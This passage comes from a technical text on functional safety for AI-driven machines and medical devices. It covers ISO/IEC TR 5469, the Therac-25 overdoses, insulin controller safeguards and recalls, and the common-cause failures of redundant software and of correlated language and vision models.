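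CISA lists small pre-trained models that help keep equipment in a known safe state among the uses of AI in local controllers, and it doesn't warn against them there. It associates language models mainly with business systems, where they work on data exported from the plant. Assessing a small model that predicts one temperature from five others is very different from assessing a chatbot, and the guidance leaves the owner to decide where between the two a particular product falls.

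For AI that influences the process, CISA recommends having a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, with set thresholds for doing so. The reactor's control system could, for example, return to a fixed recipe whenever the AI's set-point leaves an approved range or arrives late. Manual fallback is harder to keep ready because it needs regular practice. A crew that has not run the reactor by hand for two years cannot be relied on to do it well in an emergency.

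CISA also wants owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. It warns that when AI acts directly on the process, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. In a layer of protection analysis, however, human approval may not be independent of the AI. If the AI recommends 200 °C and displays a chart explaining why that is safe, an operator who approves the change because of the chart has not checked it independently. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses. An operator who has time to make these checks, and makes them, might deserve some credit in the analysis. But nobody can make them every few minutes for a whole shift, so an optimiser that continually adjusts the set-point needs automatic limits.

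The guidance is voluntary, and CISA observes that current international AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing. TR 5469 is closer to what a plant engineer needs. ISO/IEC, the two international standards bodies that published it in January 2024, distinguish three ways in which AI and functional safety can meet:

- AI performs part of a safety function.
- Conventional safety functions protect people from equipment that AI controls.
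- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The resin reactor belongs to the second group, as long as the safety system stays conventional. The report also gives an example of a finer classification, based on how closely the AI is involved with safety. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels of that classification to the reactor. India adopted the report's text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

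| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system, making decisions (A1) or only supporting it, for example with diagnostics (A2) | A model decides when to stop the feed, or looks for wear in the shutdown valves |
| B | Helps to develop the safety system | A model drafts the shutdown logic |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An optimiser changes how often the safety system has to act |
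| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A model forecasts resin sales and has no connection to the plant |

TR 5469 puts an optimiser with no access to the safety system at level C, not at level D as an owner might expect, and gives a change in the demand rate as its example. The second broken calculation shows why this is right, because the safety system became inadequate even though the AI never touched its software or settings.

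Under the classification, a model at levels A to C may learn only during development, so the optimiser could not keep training itself on the running reactor. This restriction is meant to prevent continued learning from moving a model away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Level D permits learning in operation.

TR 5469 also classifies components by whether engineers know how to assure the technology. A component belongs to Class I if existing safety standards are enough, Class II if engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods, and Class III if no adequate methods were known when the report was written. TR 5469 predicts that deep learning models will fall mostly into Classes II and III, and it offers no route to using Class III components above level D.

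TR 5469 is informative, so a company cannot comply with it as it can with IEC 61511. A technical specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The proposal, posted by the British standards body BSI as *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, states that the general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively and that this makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The first part will contain the requirements, and *Artificial intelligence*, the project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes it as for use with existing safety standards. The other two parts will contain guidance and worked examples.

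None of this was ready for use in autumn 2026. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April. In June, Reynolds & Moore advertised a webinar on the future direction of the requirements part, with a speaker who is a voting member of the working group. The company's notice for a mid-October course still described the specification as a draft.

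### Whether AI should help with protection

Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) for keeping AI out of protection altogether. He expects AI to gain authority over hazardous plants because the economic incentives are strong. He thinks the danger depends more on what an AI is allowed to change than on how capable it is. A mediocre model can overheat a reactor if it sets the temperatures, while a very capable model that only gives advice can mislead an operator.

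Koelemij would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate if people can monitor and override it, but would not let it change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions, or bypass safeguards. He wants protection layers to be deterministic, separately validated, and architecturally separate from any adaptive or probabilistic system.

Koelemij's argument, like the light curtain at the packing bench, relies on the principle that protection acting directly on the hazard works whatever the cause. He also points out that most safeguards for AI try to influence how a model behaves, and that the field has few equivalents of a smaller vessel or a cooler heating medium. He offers no accident data, and no AI-run plant has the operating record needed to settle the matter. But the reactor calculation supports his argument, since the design passed with an AI that made a dangerous mistake every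 year and failed when the AI could influence another layer.

The rule has few drawbacks at a reactor because temperature and pressure sensors measure the danger directly. It has more where no simple sensor can. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, raises the opposing argument in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He writes that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he took the risk, but that at some point he might instead have to explain why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. He reports that some colleagues think that day will never come, and that others think it has already passed for applications simpler than driverless cars.

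Putting a learned guard in front of a simple one should at least partly satisfy both men. The learned model may request an early shutdown but cannot block or delay one, and the conventional layers meet the owner's limit without it. This arrangement fits level C of TR 5469, which includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical.

Unnecessary shutdowns are the main drawback of letting the model shut down the process. Each one operates the valves and interrupts production, and restarting a reactor is one of the crew's more hazardous jobs. The owner therefore has to count the model's shutdowns among the demands on the safety system, and withdraw its authority to trigger them if there are too many. Sending the model's requests through the operator avoids some unnecessary shutdowns but adds alarms.

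Using AI inside the safety function, and taking credit for it in the calculation, is much harder to justify. TR 5469 recommends architectures that can tolerate an AI failure over attempts to improve the AI alone. One option is a conventional backup, such as a second controller or a power cutoff, with a monitor that decides when to use it. Another is a supervisor that confines the AI's output to safe limits. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that overly simple limits can leave the AI doing little more than following the limiter, which defeats the purpose of installing it. The monitor may also use AI, but the designer then has to justify treating it as independent of the AI it monitors.

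To receive credit, a protection layer also needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and engineers cannot calculate one for a learned component with the proof-test formula, λT/2. That formula applies to a part that works when new and breaks at an unknown time before the next test. A model's blind spots are systematic failures that are present from the day of installation, and yearly tests with the usual scenarios will never reveal them. The model's PFD is the share of real demands that it misses, which engineers have to estimate by testing it on demands.

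The 3/n rule applies per demand as well as per hour. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model misses no more than one runaway in ten, the minimum for SIL 1, engineers need to test it on about 30 runaways with no misses. They need about 300 for one in a hundred and 3,000 for one in a thousand. A good simulator can produce that many in an afternoon, so sample size is not an obstacle at the lower levels. As with simulated robots, the difficulty is showing that the simulator matches reality, which gets harder as the model's inputs grow in number and variety. Engineers may be able to show this for six temperature readings from a well-understood reaction, but the case is far weaker for a camera view of a workshop.

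Some engineers think that a function that is claimed to reduce risk less than tenfold, which puts it below SIL 1, should face only light regulation. Kindermann is wary of that. He has seen people feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves well, and he would still ask them for requirements management, version control and solid proof that the concept works.

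## Protection outside the software in medical devices

Engineers still study the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as an example of what can happen when software replaces hardware protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. Its manufacturer, AECL, had reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had protective circuits, independent of the software, that kept the beam off when its settings were wrong. AECL left some of this protection out of the Therac-25 and relied largely on software instead.

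### How the overdoses happened

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which had to be in the beam's path. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened when the settings for the two treatments got mixed up at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986.

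A patient was due to receive 180 rads of electrons. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and, being an experienced typist, quickly changed it to "e". One part of the program had already read the "x" and begun setting the magnets that steer the beam. Setting them took about eight seconds, and that part of the program did not detect the correction. Another part read the "e" and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The machine was then ready to fire an X-ray-strength beam with no target in the way, and the software apparently had no check that the two settings matched.

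The screen showed "beam ready" and the operator started the treatment. The machine stopped almost at once with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested, probably because the beam was too strong for the dose sensors to measure. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed a key to continue, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was off and the audio monitor did not work. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads over about a centimetre of his back. He died five months later. In April the same sequence of keystrokes led to an overdose of a second patient at the hospital, who died within three weeks.

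After the first accident, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out that the fault depended on typing speed. The physicist had to practise before he could trigger it at will.

AECL's safety claims had also made hospitals less likely to suspect the machine. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the Therac-25 and told customers that its hazard analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a figure that no feasible amount of testing could have supported. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed striped burns on her hip, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure.

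The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses blew on that machine up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, and then the trouble stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the school's physicist traced the blown fuses to students who edited the settings in unusual ways. The protective circuits had been catching the error, but the blown fuses had looked like a minor electrical problem.

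Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of a whole system and not of its software, so software with a good record in one machine may be unsafe in another. The same applies to a learned component. If the packing robot works behind a light curtain for three years without hurting anyone, that record is evidence about the model and the curtain together, so the company cannot use it to justify removing the curtain. A log of every time the curtain tripped, with the reason, would be much better evidence about the model.

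### What the medical standards require

Three standards now cover most of what went wrong. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider risk controls in the same order as IEC 61508. Suppose a learned model drives a robot that bends and straightens a stroke patient's elbow. The manufacturer should first look for a safe design, such as a motor too weak to injure the joint. If the job needs a stronger motor, the manufacturer should add protective measures, such as a mechanical stop and a clutch that slips above a set force. Warnings and training come last because they work only if people understand, remember and follow them, and nobody at the hospital could interpret the warning "Malfunction 54".

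IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to remain safe, or its risk to remain acceptable, when any one thing goes wrong. Under this single-fault rule, a fault and any other fault it causes count as one. Designers can meet the rule with one safeguard that is extremely unlikely to fail, such as reinforced insulation. They can also use two safeguards, provided that someone or something will detect the failure of the first before the second fails, or that the second is very unlikely to fail during the device's life.

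The elbow robot's model will sometimes give a dangerous command in ordinary use. Counting such a command as the single fault, and so assuming that the clutch works, would underestimate the risk. A more cautious designer would treat dangerous commands as normal and consider what happens when the clutch seizes. Under that approach, the robot needs a second safeguard, or a test before each session that reveals a seized clutch.

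IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software. Its 2015 version grades software by the harm it could contribute to after safeguards outside the software are considered. Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, because there is no accepted way to calculate how likely failure is.

| Class | What could happen if the software fails, given the outside safeguards | Main development work |
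|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Requirements, system testing, control of changes and problems |
| B | Unacceptable risk of a non-serious injury | The above, plus a documented architecture and checks on the software's parts and how they fit together |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | The above, plus a detailed design for each unit |

A safeguard outside the software, whether hardware, a separate software system or a clinical procedure, can therefore lower the software's class. IEC published these rules nearly three decades after the accidents. Under them, the faulty editing code might have been class A in the Therac-20, where the circuits stopped the beam, and class C in the Therac-25.

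Class C is a poor fit for learned components because engineers cannot write a detailed design for each part of a trained network and then check the network against it. With a reliable clutch and mechanical stop, the manufacturer of the elbow robot could argue for a lower class and avoid that problem.

The argument works only if the safeguards cover every way the model could seriously hurt someone. A clutch limits force but not repetition, so it would not protect a healing elbow from being bent 5,000 times. If software decides when the clutch releases, that software has to meet the requirements of the higher class. Software control of safeguards is a common weakness. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25*, a follow-up three decades after the accidents, that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

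### Insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is a harder case because switching the machine off is also dangerous. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to keep their blood glucose down. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose every five minutes, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death. A short pause in delivery is usually safe, but too little insulin over some hours leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

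Dose limits are the first protection. Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ+ gives an automatic correction dose if it predicts that glucose will go above 180 mg/dL. Dexcom's *Connect with the Tandem Mobi system* explains that it calculates the dose needed to reach 110 mg/dL, but delivers only 60 percent of it. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the predicted level is 250. The full correction is (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units, and the pump gives 1.68. If the sensor is reading 80 too high, the true level is heading for 170. The full dose would bring it down to 30, which could be fatal, while the reduced dose brings it to 86, which is normal. (This leaves out insulin from earlier doses. Insulin acts for several hours, so a good limit has to count those doses too.)

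The second protection is to pause insulin delivery when glucose is low or falling. A pause cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the controller has to act on predicted glucose levels. Control-IQ+ predicts them 30 minutes ahead.

Controllers also need a way to handle missing data. Insulet's Omnipod 5 switches to a simpler mode after 20 minutes without a sensor reading. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it then gives no more than the preset basal rate, a steady background dose, until valid readings return. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) makes this kind of protection a legal requirement. Manufacturers must show that treatment stays safe when communication fails and that the controller can handle out-of-range data. The controller may normally use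 only sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for the purpose.

Plausible but false readings are harder to guard against. The drug hydroxyurea can make the sensor read too high, so the Omnipod 5 may give too much insulin. A pause or low-glucose alarm that relies on the same sensor will not help, just as the reactor's alarm failed to sound when it shared a drifting sensor with the control system. The FDA warns against using the controller while taking the drug, but a warning is the weakest kind of control in ISO 14971. The dose limit and the fallback are also software, so they do not protect patients as the Therac-20's circuits did.

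Insulet tested the Omnipod 5 on 240 people for 13 weeks, without a separate control group. Children's glucose was in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL 68.0 percent of the time, up from 52.5 percent on their usual treatment. For adolescents and adults, the figure rose from 64.7 to 73.9 percent. There were three episodes of severe low glucose, none attributed to the device, and one case of ketoacidosis possibly related to it.

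These are good results for everyday control, but 240 people for 13 weeks is only 60 person-years. There were no device-related episodes of severe low glucose, but by the 3/n rule this rules out only rates above one per 20 person-years. Among 100,000 users, there could still be up to 5,000 episodes a year. FDA also considered the trial too small to compare rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis, and said it would order a further study after the device went on sale.

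### What has gone wrong with insulin pumps

Insulin pump recalls, which include software corrections as well as removals, show which protections failed in use. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) lists a recall of 122,958 Tandem pumps that began in August 2025. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, the pumps could deliver an unexpected automatic correction dose when paired with a certain sensor.

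In other cases the protective action was itself the hazard. Beta Bionics corrected its iLet pump in March 2026 because a software fault could delay sensor readings and then switch users to dosing without them. In that mode the pump did not reduce or suspend insulin for low glucose unless the user entered a blood glucose reading. FDA attributed the problem to software change control, the way the company managed changes to its software.

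Tandem's Mobi pump has a small motor that vibrates to alert the user. ItsRecalled's *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump* describes a software fault that could cause the pump to wrongly detect a failure of this motor and stop delivering insulin. When Mugglehead published *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps*, the FDA had reported four serious injuries and no deaths. A false alarm that stops the packing robot slightly reduces production, but one that stops the pump can put someone in hospital, so the pump's designers have to limit false alarms as carefully as missed failures.

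A better controller would not have prevented some of the other failures. Express Scripts' *Medical Device Correction for Omnipod 5 Pods* reports 18 serious adverse events after some pods left the factory with small tears in their internal tubing. If insulin leaks out before it reaches the body, the controller will detect rising glucose and order more insulin, much of which may also leak. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026* reports that Medtronic found its MiniMed pumps could deliver too much insulin when the pump was above the point where insulin enters the body, and too little when it was below.

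### Learned components in insulin systems

It is unclear whether any insulin system on the market uses a learned component to set doses. The FDA's summary for the Omnipod 5 describes software that predicts glucose from sensor readings and user settings, which conventional control methods can do. Researchers have tested neural networks in trials.

One of these networks, in a system called AIDANET, was trained to imitate a conventional dosing algorithm. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review, describes a trial by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults used the network for a week. It took up about 11 kilobytes, compared with 3,500 for the earlier version. In 99 percent of cases its small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and there were no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.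 Most learned components have no written specification, but the original algorithm nearly serves as one here, because engineers can run it on the same inputs and compare the doses. They could test how faithfully the network copies the algorithm on millions of simulated patients, although this would not establish that the algorithm itself is safe.

A network that does something new is harder to check. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a network that detects meals and gives insulin for them, so that users do not have to enter what they eat. It detected 83.3 percent of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average, but 16.6 percent of its detections were false. At that rate, it would routinely give insulin for meals that nobody ate. A separate limit on automatic meal doses could make these errors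 much less dangerous, but it would also leave some real meals undertreated.

### New guidance on machine learning

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). It adds no requirements to ISO 14971. The final draft advised manufacturers to decide what performance is acceptable before they test a model, so that the results cannot influence the criteria. It also recommended that the risk team include people who understand the clinical work and people who understand machine learning.

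The certification and testing organisation NSF reviewed the published text in July in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), and particularly valued a table that traces hazards such as poor data, bias and excessive trust in the device to possible harms and controls. The guidance also has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning, and treats planned retraining and continuous learning as separate cases with different risks. But NSF found that the guidance rarely specifies how much testing is enough. For example, it mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance without developing either.

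The guidance does not cover devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF thinks this boundary will be hard to draw, because a manufacturer can restrict a language model to a few fixed answers so that it works much like the classifiers the guidance does cover. Vision-language-action models are usually built on language models, so a medical robot driven by one would probably fall outside the guidance, though ISO 14971 itself would still apply.

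### What US clearance tests

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Reviewers compare the purpose and technology of the two devices and decide whether any differences raise new questions about safety. Manufacturers generally do not have to test the device on patients before selling it.

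Automated insulin controllers face stricter rules. The FDA assessed Control-IQ, the first of the current type, without an equivalent device to compare it with. In 2019 it set special requirements for the whole category, including clinical data and a study of whether users can operate the device safely. Insulet then obtained clearance for the Omnipod 5 by comparing it with Control-IQ, but still had to run the 240-person trial.

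Later changes can rest on less evidence. In December 2025 FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm that has a glucose target of 100 mg/dL instead of 110 and lets users stay in automated mode after they acknowledge a certain alert. Insulet supported the lower target with a simulated trial and compared the results with real-world data at the old target. Simulation is a reasonable way to study a change of 10 mg/dL if the simulated patients include the unusual ones most likely to have dangerously low glucose.

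A chain of comparisons can be weak even if each one is sound. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next, because many of the older devices were never properly validated either. The Therac machines suggest that a comparison may also miss the loss of a safeguard. A reviewer who compared the Therac-25 with the Therac-20 would have found a similar purpose and some of the same code, but the most important difference was that the Therac-25 lacked the older machine's protective circuits. A comparison for a learned controller therefore needs to include the safeguards around it.

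*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Among the recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for those that had been validated.

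In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap narrowed a great deal when Ren and colleagues allowed for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. These data therefore do not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls, though they may well do so.

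The type of device made a clearer difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with hardware, but 2.1 percent of the software-only devices. Embodied AI belongs with the first group, though that group's higher rate may partly reflect ordinary hardware faults like the torn tubing. Both studies are also better evidence about reading scans than about controlling machines, because 692 of the 903 devices were for radiology, where a doctor can usually check the result before anyone acts on it.

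## Why layers that look independent fail together

A layer of protection analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of its layers, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two layers each fail on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on one demand in a million. But if everything that disables one also disables the other, both fail on one demand in 1,000, and the second layer adds no protection.

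Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Engineers often describe where with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. If each of two layers fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each of two layers fails on 1 in 1,000 demands (p = 0.001) and 5 percent of those failures have a cause that disables both layers (β = 0.05), shared causes contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the pair's failure probability and coincidence contributes 9 × 10⁻⁷. The pair fails about once in 20,000 demands, some 50 times as often as it would if the layers failed independently.

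| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Two | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A third layer hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Halving β would almost halve the risk, so an owner with two layers usually gains more by separating them than by adding a third. Engineers tend to choose β by judgment, after checking whether the layers share things like a cable route, a supplier or a maintenance crew, so it is less certain than the p it multiplies.

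### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data, checked it against 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

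Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently.

The shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled only one of the two possible cases. Programs from both universities had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been corrected through earlier use.

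The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short and covered one problem. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it had examined only one aspect of the method, whether the versions failed independently. They had already accepted in the original paper that voting might still be useful.

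In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting still reduced failures. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program.

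That average does not show that voting removed the individual errors but left the common one almost untouched. One very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387, and two sound partners could outvote it. About a third of the groups still failed, some 416 times each, because at least two members shared a fault. Many agents had drawn the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

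### Some inputs are harder than others

A NASA report had already explained how programs can fail together when their authors never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. They let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that would fail on input x, so θ measures how hard the input is. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

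chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two programs' failure probabilities, which is how often both would fail if their failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it can't be negative. Separately written programs therefore fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

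Suppose the average program fails on one input in 1,000. If no program fails on 98 percent of inputs, and one program in 20 fails on each of the remaining 2 percent, two programs fail together on 0.02 × 0.05² of inputs, or one in 20,000. A 5 percent beta factor gives the same result, though these programs share no code, staff or equipment. If the difficult inputs are only 0.2 percent of the total, and half of all programs fail on each of them, two programs fail together on one input in 2,000.

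Voting can even increase the error rate on the hardest inputs. If 60 percent of programs get an input wrong, a majority vote of three programs chosen at random will be wrong 65 percent of the time.

When two layers work in different ways, each has its own pattern of difficulty, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance. The covariance measures how far the two patterns rise and fall together, and it can be zero or negative. A worker in a dark apron may be hard for a camera to pick out against a dark wall, but still breaks the beams of a light curtain. This difference in how they work is a better reason to pair a camera with a light curtain than that different companies made them.

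### Dissimilar flight computers

Aircraft makers deliberately build differences into their flight controls. On an Airbus, each flight control computer has two channels that work out the same command and check each other. If the channels disagree, the computer switches itself off and another takes over. *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture* lists five computers, any one of which can run the control software. Different teams wrote the software for the channels in different programming languages. The primary and secondary computers have different processors, with chips from different manufacturers, and the secondary software is simpler because it provides only the critical functions. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the A320 has four different software packages.

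Boeing's 777 has three primary flight computers of the same design, each containing three different types of processor. FlightGlobal reports that four other, mainly analogue units drive the control surfaces. These units can pass on the pilot's commands directly if the digital computers fail. The Space Shuttle had four computers with identical software and a fifth with different software, in case one fault disabled all four.

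Comparing two channels requires less diversity than voting does. The comparison detects any error unless both channels are wrong in the same way at the same moment. But the system then needs a safe response to a disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system, since the crew could land without it. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement turned the signals red.

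A manufacturer still cannot multiply two programs' failure rates and claim the result as the rate at which both fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that aircraft need. Showing that two programs fail together no more than once in a million demands takes three million demands without a joint failure, as many as it takes to show the same rate for a single program. So Airbus also develops each program to the strictest aviation standard, and treats dissimilarity as protection against any remaining errors.

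Using separate teams does not protect against a wrong requirement, because both teams will produce the same wrong behaviour if they follow it faithfully. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents to faulty requirements, including the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Learned components have more ways to fail together than conventional programs do. Two packing models from different companies may have been trained on the same public recordings of robots or adapted from the same general-purpose base model. They may also take their images from the same camera.

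Adding other types of sensor helps with some problems, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It helps much less with a calibration error, in which the system is wrong about where its sensors are pointing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that such an error shifts objects in the combined picture while each sensor still appears healthy. Weather and wear can also combine to produce false objects that look like ordinary clutter, and detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

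The same scenes can be hard even for models with nothing in common. *HiBug2* (2025) sorted street images into small groups by features such as visibility and background clutter, and measured how accurately four object detectors outlined the cars and pedestrians in each group. The detectors' worst tenths of groups overlapped by 86 percent on average, compared with about 10 percent for unrelated rankings. For four sizes of a model that locates people's limbs, the overlap was 73 percent, and they had trouble with people who were lying down or wearing black. The dark apron in the packing robot example may therefore be a problem for most systems on the market that combine cameras with a model.

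These percentages don't measure the chance of joint failure, because a badly placed outline is not the same as a missed pedestrian. The pattern also depends on the task, and three models that classified bears shared only 31 percent of their worst groups.

Researchers have studied language models much more than vision-language-action models, which are usually built on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer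 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. Models may choose the same wrong option because it is more tempting than the others, and where the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on a correct answer that the test marks wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowing for tempting options. They measured similarity by how much the text of the models' answers had in common when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared error averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models roughly halved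 shared error but did not reduce it to chance.

Having models write programs is closer to the Knight and Leveson experiment. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined their programs by majority vote. A vote among five programs was fully correct 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a single program. That gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have given, and the share fell to 24 percent when all five programs came from one model. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a protective layer is most likely to be needed.

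Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways. They studied different tasks and models, so both may be right. A designer cannot infer that two models are independent from their accuracy or who made them, and has to measure independence for that pair on the job they will do.

### What an ensemble may claim

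An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a system combines or compares. Suppose the packing robot uses two models and stops whenever they disagree. The danger is then that both make the same mistake. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured something similar for models that must click the right point on a computer screen. The last two columns of the table use its results to show by what factor a second check would reduce undetected errors.

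| First model | Errors repeated by a second call of the same model | Errors repeated by a different model | Reduction, same model | Reduction, different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% | 1.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

Pairing a model with a different one clearly works better. But an independent protection layer has to reduce risk at least tenfold, and none of these pairs comes close to that. Between 29 and 48 percent of their failures are shared, compared with 5 percent in the earlier example with two layers. These results come from models clicking on a screen, so models that move a robot's arm could do better or worse.

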